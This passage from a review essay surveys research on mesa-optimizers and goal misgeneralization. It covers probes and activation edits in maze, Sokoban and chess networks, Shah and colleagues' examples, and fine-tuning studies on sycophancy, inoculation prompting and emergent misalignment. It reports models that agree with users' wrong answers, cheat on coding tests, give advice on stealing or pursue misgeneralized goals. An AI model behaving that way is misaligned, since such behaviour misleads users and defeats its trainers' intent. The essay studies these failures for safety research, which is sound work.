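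The advantage depends on how well the planner predicts the effects of its actions in new surroundings. If it predicts them badly, it will choose bad plans, and its failure will look like incompetence. Planning can also be partial, since Barnett's more elaborate agent could use a search routine to carry out whatever its rules had selected.

The argument implies that, as conditions move further from training, a planner should remain good at reaching its wrong goal for longer than an agent that relies on rules. Hubinger and Barnett both proposed test mazes larger than any in training, but the 2022 games mainly moved or replaced objects. An experimenter could test the prediction by making the original cheese maze steadily larger and recording how often the agent still finds the corner. A slow decline would be some evidence of a general method for solving mazes, which might or might not be search.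 A sudden collapse just beyond the training sizes would suggest a collection of rules that happened to work at those sizes.

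## Looking inside networks for search and goals

Hubinger and colleagues tie a mesa-objective to a system's internal workings, so behaviour alone can't establish whether an agent has one. Researchers also have to examine the agent's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. The value and attribution tests on CoinRun began to do this, but they covered the critic's estimates and not how the agent chose its moves.

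### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. The usual linear probe multiplies the activations g by a learned vector w_k for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat k=\arg\max_k\; w_k^{\top}g$$

To probe for a plan, researchers record the network's activations at one moment and the agent's moves afterwards. They then train a probe to predict those moves from the activations, without changing the network.

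A probe may accurately predict an agent's route even if the network hasn't computed it. When the agent sees the whole maze, its input contains everything needed to work out the route, so a powerful probe might compute the route itself. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on the raw image or on the activations of a network with random parameters. Even if the probe is less accurate in both cases, the trained network may contain the information without using it.

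Causal intervention addresses this second problem. Researchers change some activations while the network is running and watch what the agent does. If changing the apparent plan to "left" makes the agent go left, later parts of the network must depend on those activations. Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change will disrupt almost any network. The change in behaviour should match a prediction made beforehand, and random changes of the same size shouldn't produce it.

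Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a wide gap between how well probes predicted the agent's behavior and how well edits based on them changed it. One probe predicted which way the agent would leave each square, with an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalizes both misses and false alarms.) When they edited the activations to change the probe's answer, the agent's move changed to match in only 7.1 percent of cases. A probe for the directions in which boxes would move scored 86.4, and edits based on it worked in 49.3 percent of cases. That is about seven times as often, a much larger difference than the probe scores suggested.

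### What the maze agent tracks

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the inner workings of one of the cheese-maze agents. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these networks, each with the cheese in a different-sized region at the top right. This one was trained with a region of 5 by 5 squares, unlike the original Maze I agent, whose cheese was always in the same square. It usually pursued cheese outside the top right, which the networks with the two smallest regions didn't do at all. In mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time.

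Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of grids, called channels, and each grid is roughly a map of the picture. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels, each 16 by 16, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, a replacement from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, such replacements changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point 11 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else. The channels seem to affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, though the 11 percent suggests they carry something else as well. A second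 measure, the average change in the agent's action probabilities over whole mazes, showed a weaker contrast (0.88 against 1.26 percent).

The best-known result came from changing a single number. The researchers set one activation in channel 55 to a high value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place, and the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a target square and computed their geometric mean:

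$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

In 13 by 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The score is an average per step, so the chance of completing a long route is much lower. If a square ten steps away has a score of 0.647, the probability that the agent reaches it without a detour is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3 percent. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach, and putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit. The researchers infer that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese that they didn't find.

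They also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from the activations for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese had been hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector measured how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more strongly, so the vector probably carries information about where the cheese is.

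This is solid evidence that a location encoded in the network steers the agent, but weak evidence that the network represents an objective. Moving a pin on a driver's map changes where the driver ends up, whether the driver compares routes or just turns toward the pin at every junction. The researchers didn't look for options and a ranking of them inside the network, which they would also have needed to find to show a mesa-objective.

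### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it follows. Their main evidence is that three distances help predict whether the agent will reach the cheese. These are the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese. A simple statistical model using them was 82.4 percent accurate, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

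Because of the walls, the straight-line distance to the cheese is irrelevant to an agent that follows the shortest path, so an agent that responds to it may be reacting to how close the cheese looks. But the evidence for this is thin. Removing that distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7 percent. The same analysis, run on fewer mazes for 13 networks trained with different regions, gave the distance no weight in three networks and a slightly positive weight in another.

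Predictable choices also don't show that there is more than one goal. A planner with a single objective might value the cheese at 10 and the corner at 8, and discount both by 10 percent for every step. If both are five steps away, the cheese is worth 5.9 and the corner 4.7, so the planner goes to the cheese. If the cheese is ten steps away and the corner is still five, the cheese is worth only 3.5, so the planner goes to the corner. To an observer, it would look like an agent that switches goals according to context.

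A further experiment fits the idea of separate goals somewhat better. The researchers made a second vector that draws the agent toward the top right. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the two attractions are at least partly independent inside the network. They could still be two terms of one objective. "Several context-dependent goals" is a good description of this agent's behavior, and a better one than "it wants the corner", but it does not explain how the agent chooses among them.

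### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied DRC, a 2019 network design with three recurrent layers that run three times before every move. DRC has no built-in planner, but it has memory, which should favour search according to the theory. It is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it solves more levels if it can compute for a few steps before its first move.

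*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The researchers looked for plans with probes that predicted, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the level. Together, their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five steps.

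For the causal test, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for the right direction to the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
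|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded in about 30 percent of cases in most columns, and some did much better than others, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The probe vectors did much better than random vectors in every column. After the edit, the plan that the probes read from the network often changed too, which suggests that the agent took the long route because it had a different plan.

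This shows that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the network replaces a path that has a problem.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at similar times in other episodes. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to stall while its plan was unfinished.

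### From a plan to a search

A network can have a plan without having searched for it. In 2024 the team defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network didn't do this. A probe for the value of each plan had failed, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

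A year later, the same group reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's channels directly instead of relying on probes. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. A high value in a "box right" channel at a square means that a box will move right from that square. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

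They then traced how the network builds a path:

1. The first layers mark a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Learned filters extend these marks one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path that has hit a dead end and erase it. Another path can then grow in its place.
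4. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The group tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. In one level, they forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network's path went straight through the wall. In another level, which had two equally good paths, they cut the connections between the competing directions, and both paths stayed active. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had the same main parts.

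Taufeeque and colleagues write that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that their result settles the question. The search half of this claim seems largely right. The network generates partial paths, drops those that fail and chooses among those that remain. It doesn't list complete plans and score each one, but the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require that.

The objective is harder to find. The group suggests that the strength of a path's activation works like an estimate of its value, with positive values coming from targets and negative ones from walls. But these values don't account for path length, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. The network usually finds short paths anyway, because paths grow at a steady rate and a short one connects first.

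To check this, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The experiment thus separated connecting first from being short, and showed that the first is a proxy for the second. It is debatable whether connecting first is also an objective. A preference that comes only from how fast paths grow isn't "explicitly represented" in any obvious sense, and nobody could edit it the way one edits a number. The marks on the targets are a better candidate, since they determine where paths lead.

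### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a hand-written tree search. The researchers studied the network without the search, so that it picked each move in a single pass through 15 layers. Its designers had trained it to imitate the results of an earlier version's search, so training rewarded it for anticipating what a search would find.

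The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. Each puzzle was paired with a slightly altered board on which the best move was different, and activations from the altered board were copied into the original one square at a time. If the network looks ahead, the square where its own second move will land should matter more than most. In the tenth layer, changing the activations on that square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most sensitive other square on each board, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, gave an average reduction of 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to about 37 percent.

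The team also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the later move's landing square to the immediate move's landing square. Setting one number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the later move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same probe on a network with random parameters.

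This network keeps no memory from one move to the next, so a feedforward network can look ahead at least a little. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrent layers. The lack of memory in the original goal misgeneralization agents is therefore weaker evidence against search than the theory suggested.

Search requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the network does this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence that the network considers alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. These studies trace the moves the network considers but don't identify a standard by which it would rank them.

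*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to test whether look-ahead fails on them or runs normally and is overridden. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. A network can apparently search and then act on something else, so finding search inside an agent that goes to the wrong place wouldn't show that the search caused the mistake.

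### Search and a wrong goal in one network

No study up to 2026 appears to have found both internal search and a misgeneralized goal in the same network.

| Network | Internal plans | Comparison of plans | What stands in for an objective | Wrong goal after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | Not tested | Not tested | Channels that mark the cheese | Yes, in some mazes |
| Sokoban | Yes, and edits to them change behaviour | Yes, between partial paths | Marks on targets, strength of paths | No, apart from ignoring path length |
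| Chess | Yes, in selected puzzles | Some evidence | None located | Not tested |

The Sokoban network comes closest, because the value it assigns to paths differs from its training reward. But Taufeeque and colleagues revealed the difference by writing half-built paths into the network's memory, not by giving the agent a new kind of level. The effect was also tiny. Six extra pushes reduced the reward by about 0.6, compared with 10 for finishing a level, and the box still reached its target. The researchers call the difference benign.

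Brown and Young model their agents' preferences with hidden variables, but these don't fill the gap either, because they describe behaviour and nobody has yet matched them to anything in the network.

### A test that would combine them

The obvious next experiment is to produce goal misgeneralization in a network where researchers can already read the agent's plans. The cheese maze is a poor setting for this because the agent never has two routes to compare. Sokoban is better because it offers several routes and several targets for each box.

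Suppose an agent is rewarded for pushing boxes onto targets, and in nearly all the training levels each target sits on a blue tile. In the test levels, the targets are on plain floor and the blue tiles are elsewhere. An agent that steers boxes around walls and leaves them on the blue tiles has misgeneralized, while one that jams a box in a corner has just failed. Some training runs would probably produce agents that push the boxes to the targets, which would be useful for comparison.

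The researchers would then look for the marks from which the network builds paths backward. In a misgeneralizing agent, these marks should appear on the blue tiles. Taufeeque and colleagues have already found eight channels that mostly mark targets, so finding the marks may not be hard. The important step is to change the marks without directly changing the paths, then see whether the network builds new paths.

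| Edit | Expected if the network searches for paths to what it marks | Expected if learned rules link cues to moves |
|---|---|---|
| Move a mark to a square behind a wall | A new path forms around the wall before the agent sets off | The agent heads toward the mark and gets stuck, or behaves erratically |
| Strengthen one of two marks, with a possible path to each | Both paths appear, then the path to the stronger mark wins | The agent may change direction, but no competing paths appear |
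| Change the weights so that targets produce marks and blue tiles don't | Paths lead to targets in every new level | Behaviour improves in some kinds of level only |

Moving a mark changes only the goal location that the network represents in one level, much as the edits to channel 55 did. The edit to the weights changes what counts as a goal, which is closer to what the theory means by an objective. If that one edit redirected the agent's plans in levels it had never seen, without reducing its skill, that would be strong evidence that the network had been searching for ways to reach the wrong goal.

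Editing the paths directly would be a good control. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they forced a bad plan on their agent and then stopped, it usually worked out a better plan and followed that. A misgeneralizing planner should also return to the blue tiles after an edit to its path. An edit to its objective should last if it is made in the weights. The network processes the picture again at every step, so it would soon restore a mark erased from its activations.

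A negative result would be hard to interpret. The maze agent kept some of its attraction to cheese in places the researchers never found, and a planner might also store its goal in several places. Strong edits can also make an agent act at random, as happened in Sokoban. Before concluding that an agent has no represented objective, experimenters would need to show that the same method works on a comparison agent whose objective they know, such as one with a hand-written planner and goal.

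## The same test in other agents and in language models

While some researchers looked for search inside networks, others applied the original test to new kinds of systems without trying to settle whether those systems performed search. Shah and colleagues began this work in 2022. They wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that would apply to any learning system, including language models, so they couldn't tie it to reinforcement learning or to a particular structure inside the network.

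### A definition without an optimizer

Shah and colleagues describe training as choosing, from a large family of functions, one that scores well on the training data. Each function turns inputs into outputs, such as observations into actions or questions into answers. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if, in a new setting, the model does some other task well instead of the intended one, even though a little tuning would make it do the intended task well.

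Langosco and colleagues had not required the model to be capable of the intended task. Most of the older vocabulary has a looser counterpart in this definition, or none:

| 2019 theory | 2022 definition |
|---|---|
| Base objective | The scoring function, which may be a reward or any other measure |
| Mesa-optimizer | Not required |
| Mesa-objective | No counterpart, since the model needn't represent a goal |
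| Behavioral objective | Any task the model does well in a given setting, so there may be several |
| Pseudo-alignment | Several goals fit the behaviour in training, and the intended one stops fitting later |

The paper describes mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the model performs search and represents its objective explicitly. Strictly, this description applies only to mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective.

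One toy example in the paper does contain an optimizer. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. It scores each flight by adding up cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night, each multiplied by a learned weight θ, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice has twice chosen a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Any weights that satisfy three conditions explain both choices:

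$$3\theta_{\text{cost}}\ge\theta_{\text{stops}},\qquad \theta_{\text{night}}\ge\theta_{\text{cost}}+\theta_{\text{stops}},\qquad \theta_{\text{cost}}+\theta_{\text{night}}\ge\theta_{\text{stops}}$$

Alice's real weights for cost, stops and night are −1, −5 and −3, which satisfy all three. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also satisfy them, but they favour expensive night flights. An assistant with the second set of weights compares flights without error and books the worst one by Alice's standards. This is a small example of a mesa-objective, but the designers wrote the search by hand, so it isn't evidence that training produces search.

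At the other extreme, Shah and colleagues also count image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization. They interpret one that labels any animal in snow a wolf as having a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. This seems too broad, because the only skill that carries over to the new images is detecting features, and almost any case of shortcut learning would meet that standard.

The definition also doesn't specify exactly how badly the model has to perform. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward, and that the 2022 definition sets no formal reference value either. Experimenters therefore have to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

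### Five examples

The main examples cover three agents trained by reinforcement learning and two language models.

| Example | Training | Change | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural Transmission | A partner visits coloured spheres in the right order | The partner visits them in a wrong order | Follows the partner and loses reward |
| Monster Gridworld | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | Episodes of 200 steps | Keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone |
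| Tree Gridworld | The agent's own early experience, when it chopped badly | The agent becomes good at chopping | Cuts down every tree |
| Linear expressions | Ten worked examples, each with two unknowns | An expression with no unknowns | Asks a needless question |
| InstructGPT | Human feedback, perhaps mostly on harmless questions | A question about stealing | Gives detailed advice |

The agent that follows its partner came from another research project that wasn't meant to produce the failure. During training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to remember the order as well as follow the partner. The agent also had to predict the partner's position as a side task, which may have made the partner more prominent, although nobody rewarded the agent for following.

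The agent kept following its partner even though it could see its own past rewards, the signal that Hubinger had proposed to falsify in one of his experiments. The partner had always been right in training, so the agent had little reason to check the partner's behavior against the rewards.

Monster Gridworld resembles Keys and Chests but has better experimental controls. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. Shields earn nothing, but if the agent is carrying one when a monster hits it, both the shield and the monster disappear. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples. Agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a grid without monsters, and in long episodes they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly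 like the 200-step agents, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as a random agent.

The random agent shows how many shields an indifferent agent would pick up by accident, and the 200-step agents show that the network can learn the intended behaviour. The 25-step agents failed only partially, since they still collected apples. As in Keys and Chests, their training contained enough information to identify the right goal, because apples brought reward and shields never did.

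Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase, because the agent never stops learning. Each tree it chops earns 1 point, and new trees appear more often when more are standing. With n trees left out of a maximum of 10, the chance of a new one at each step is

$$r=\max\!\Big(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\Big)$$

The chance of a tree growing back is about 29 percent with nine trees standing, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the grid and then got almost no reward for a long time. It eventually learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees were left.

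This is the least convincing of the agent examples, because an agent that makes a mistake once and then corrects it looks like one that hasn't finished learning. The long recovery doesn't show whether the agent was capable of the intended task, since it presumably spent much of that time waiting for new trees. The example does show that continual learning doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes. When the researchers set the minimum chance of a new tree to zero, the agent never recovered.

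Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment using a network with a recurrent layer, so lack of memory can't explain the original failure. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed, which suggests that the agent usually reached coins by accident.

### How much coaxing the examples took

When someone asked online how hard the examples had been to find, one of the researchers replied from memory that the partner-following agent and InstructGPT had required no adjustment, while Monster Gridworld had required quite a lot. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so the team made them faster. It also moved around aimlessly, possibly because apples and shields were so densely packed that planning a path brought little benefit. For the tree example, the team had wanted a version of the monster game with continual learning, but couldn't find an algorithm that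 learned it, so they removed the shields.

Another failed idea was that a language model that had summarized news articles might learn to value stating facts, and would invent some when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes did invent facts, but its behaviour was generally odd and didn't look like competent pursuit of a goal. The researcher said that language models in strange situations still look competent in some respects, but that the team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them.

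A reader concluded that strange situations don't usually lead to competent misgeneralization. The researcher agreed that this was true of systems at the time, but expected it to change as systems became more general. The handful of examples that remained after this kind of search provide little information about how common the failure is, as Shah and colleagues wrote.

### The language models of 2022

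For the arithmetic example, the team used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They kept its parameters fixed and used the ten worked dialogues in the prompt as training data. In each, a computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. All ten dialogues fit both the rule "ask for whatever is unknown" and the rule "always ask something before answering".

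The team tried 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three. Gopher generally asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but tended to ask a question even when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before answering 8, even though the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. The test clearly separates the two rules, but following the wrong one takes very little skill, since every example began with a question and copying that pattern would be enough.

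Shah and colleagues label InstructGPT only a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because nobody could say what its training had rewarded. OpenAI had tuned it on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative when answering harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people judging its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the judges would have disagreed with each other.

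The team proposed asking whether the judges would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model misgeneralized; if not, the feedback was at fault. In CoinRun, anyone can look up what earned reward, but this test depends on what people would have said about an answer they never saw.

### Training data that fit two rules

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 restore that control by using data whose ambiguity the experimenters understand. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), the closest of these to the game experiments, trains 79 small transformers from scratch to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. The training sentences fit both the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and the rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from a sentence like "The dog that can bark will run", where the first rule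 moves "can" and the second moves "will".

All 79 models were perfect on sentences like those in training. On the test sentences, they fell into two clusters, one for each rule. The experiment follows the logic of the games almost exactly, since the training data is known, the models perform perfectly in training, and the two rules give different answers on the test. It also shows that this logic depends little on goals, because neither rule is something a model could be said to pursue.

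In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing language models, training them further on a small, specialized set of examples. They trained one model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on 1,000 problems about greatest common divisors. In every problem, the user suggests a correct answer, and the reply praises the user and works through the solution. The data therefore fit both "agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user". The test measures how often the model agrees when the user suggests a wrong answer.

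They also measured how often the model solved problems when the user suggested nothing, which helps distinguish a model that defers to the user from one that can't do the arithmetic. For comparison, they trained a model on data that included corrections of mistaken users, much as the CoinRun team had added levels with randomly placed coins.

In another experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct rated restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews reversed this pattern, and the comparison model learned from reviews that didn't have the pattern. Mentioning ambiance is a coarser proxy than the coin's position because it doesn't distinguish a 3 from a 4, so the model could still improve its predictions by using the rest of the review.

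### Changing the instruction instead of the examples

Wichers and colleagues used these tests to study a remedy. In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out afterwards. If the prompt already tells the model to treat the user's answer as correct, training has less need to make it agreeable in general. A simple model in the paper puts this as

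$$\Delta T=k\,\big(T^{*}-T_{\text{prompt}}\big)$$

ΔT is how much training changes the unwanted trait, measured without the instruction. T* is the level of the trait that the training data reward, T_prompt is the level that the instruction produces before training, and k is the share of the training effect that remains once the instruction is removed. Suppose a model agrees with wrong answers 10 percent of the time, the data reward agreeing 100 percent of the time, and k is 1. Ordinary training adds 90 points, bringing the model to 100 percent. If an instruction already produces 80 percent agreement, training adds only 20 points, and the model ends at 30 percent without the instruction.

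The results roughly fit this. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work better, with a correlation of 0.90 for the reviews but only 0.57 for the maths. For the reviews, the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked poorly, so the difference between training and test prompts can't alone explain the effect. But the method was sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

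Unlike the use of randomly placed coins, the remedy doesn't require examples that separate the two rules, but someone must still identify the unwanted rule in advance. In the paper's other two settings, code that cheats on tests and toxic replies to online posts, the training answers themselves display the unwanted behaviour, so the design is no longer ambiguous.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The data fit both "answer maths this way" and "answer everything this way". On general chat prompts, where the two rules differ, the model kept both habits. When the training prompts contained "You always speak in Spanish", it answered chat in English but still often used capitals. A half-Spanish, half-French training set produced about 60 percent Spanish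 and 40 percent French in chat. Adding the instruction to the Spanish half alone led the model to answer reliably in French. Nobody had designated an intended language, so this measures which habit spreads, much as Maze II measured a preference between colour and shape.

The team also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the misalignment, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. The placebo is a good control because it keeps length and style almost constant.

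A model could fit the narrow data by writing bad code and still behave well otherwise, but training doesn't readily produce such a model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. The model's activations before the narrow training could also predict how well aligned its later answers to particular questions would be. So the outcome seems to depend heavily on what the model was like beforehand.

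### Rejecting true inventions

The example closest to ordinary practice comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which studied Tülu 3, a language model whose developers published its training data. In about 250 of the training examples, the user asks when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the reply rejects the claim. These examples fit both the rule "reject false claims" and the rule "reject claims in questions of this form". Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly answered that he hadn't.

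To test the cause, the researchers retrained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing the examples made the models reject fewer true claims, as did adding correctly answered questions about real inventions. In every case the models still rejected over 90 percent of false claims. The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that set also made the models reject fewer true claims, so the ambiguity wasn't only in the 250 examples.

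Murray and colleagues distinguish this from classic shortcut learning because training data for assistants show that a behaviour should occur but seldom specify exactly when. The distinction holds for refusals or sympathy, where people may disagree about when they are appropriate, but it is less persuasive for the inventions, where the right answer is a matter of fact.

### What "competent" means for a language model

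The basic comparison carries over well to language models, but the competence requirement is harder to apply. An agent that finds the same corner in maze after maze clearly has a difficult skill. A language model almost always writes fluent sentences, so fluency does little to rule out incompetence at the task being tested. Experimenters need a measure of the particular skill, as Wichers and colleagues had for arithmetic. The 90 percent figure for Tülu 3 is weaker evidence, since a model that rejected every claim would score 100 percent.

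The wrong goals are also much easier to pursue in language models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could check that their maze agents remained skilled by measuring how often they reached the wrong place. Researchers can measure how often a language model agrees with the user, but agreeing takes no skill, so a high score doesn't show that the model is using its abilities to bring about agreement. Most of these results look more like cue following than like the maze agent's navigation, so they give little support to the argument that a capable system with the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incapable one.

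### What a language model has already seen

In CoinRun, experimenters know which levels the agent trained on. A language model has usually trained on an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning, including many conversations in which someone is wrong. A mistaken user is therefore new relative to the fine-tuning data but not to the model's training as a whole. The proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes two goals that agree throughout training, and nobody can check that condition over everything a large language model has trained on.

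Earlier training can also determine which rule a model learns from ambiguous data. Arghal and colleagues suspect that their model pursued useless keys because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Tan and colleagues tested this idea by first teaching a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish almost as well as naming the language did. The same approach worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

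Brown and Young found a similar dependence in mazes, where they controlled the agents' entire training history. Agents trained on one object and then another kept valuing features of the first, even when those features played no part in the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could substantially change the agent's final preferences. An experiment that fine-tunes a language model therefore tests the combined effect of the new data and everything the model learned before.

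One separating test may not be enough, because a rule that seems to have disappeared may still apply under some conditions. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), harmless prompts that resemble the training instruction can still trigger misaligned behaviour after inoculation, even when standard tests suggest that it has gone. The maze experimenters could vary the cheese's position over a limited grid, but there is no similarly limited set of prompts to test in a language model.

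### What became of the mesa-optimizer

The language-model papers explain their results through learned traits, correlations in the data and pressure from training, without appealing to mesa-optimization. Tan and colleagues cite the 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues for undesired generalization. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment as cases of unintended generalization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin game to introduce goal misgeneralization, which it attributes to incorrect general lessons learned from training data.

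Some teaching still uses the older term. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces mesa-optimizers and compares one that has the wrong objective to a classifier for which "white means dog" happened to work in training. The comparison explains the ambiguity well, but it can mislead, because a classifier can link white to dogs without planning or having an objective of its own.
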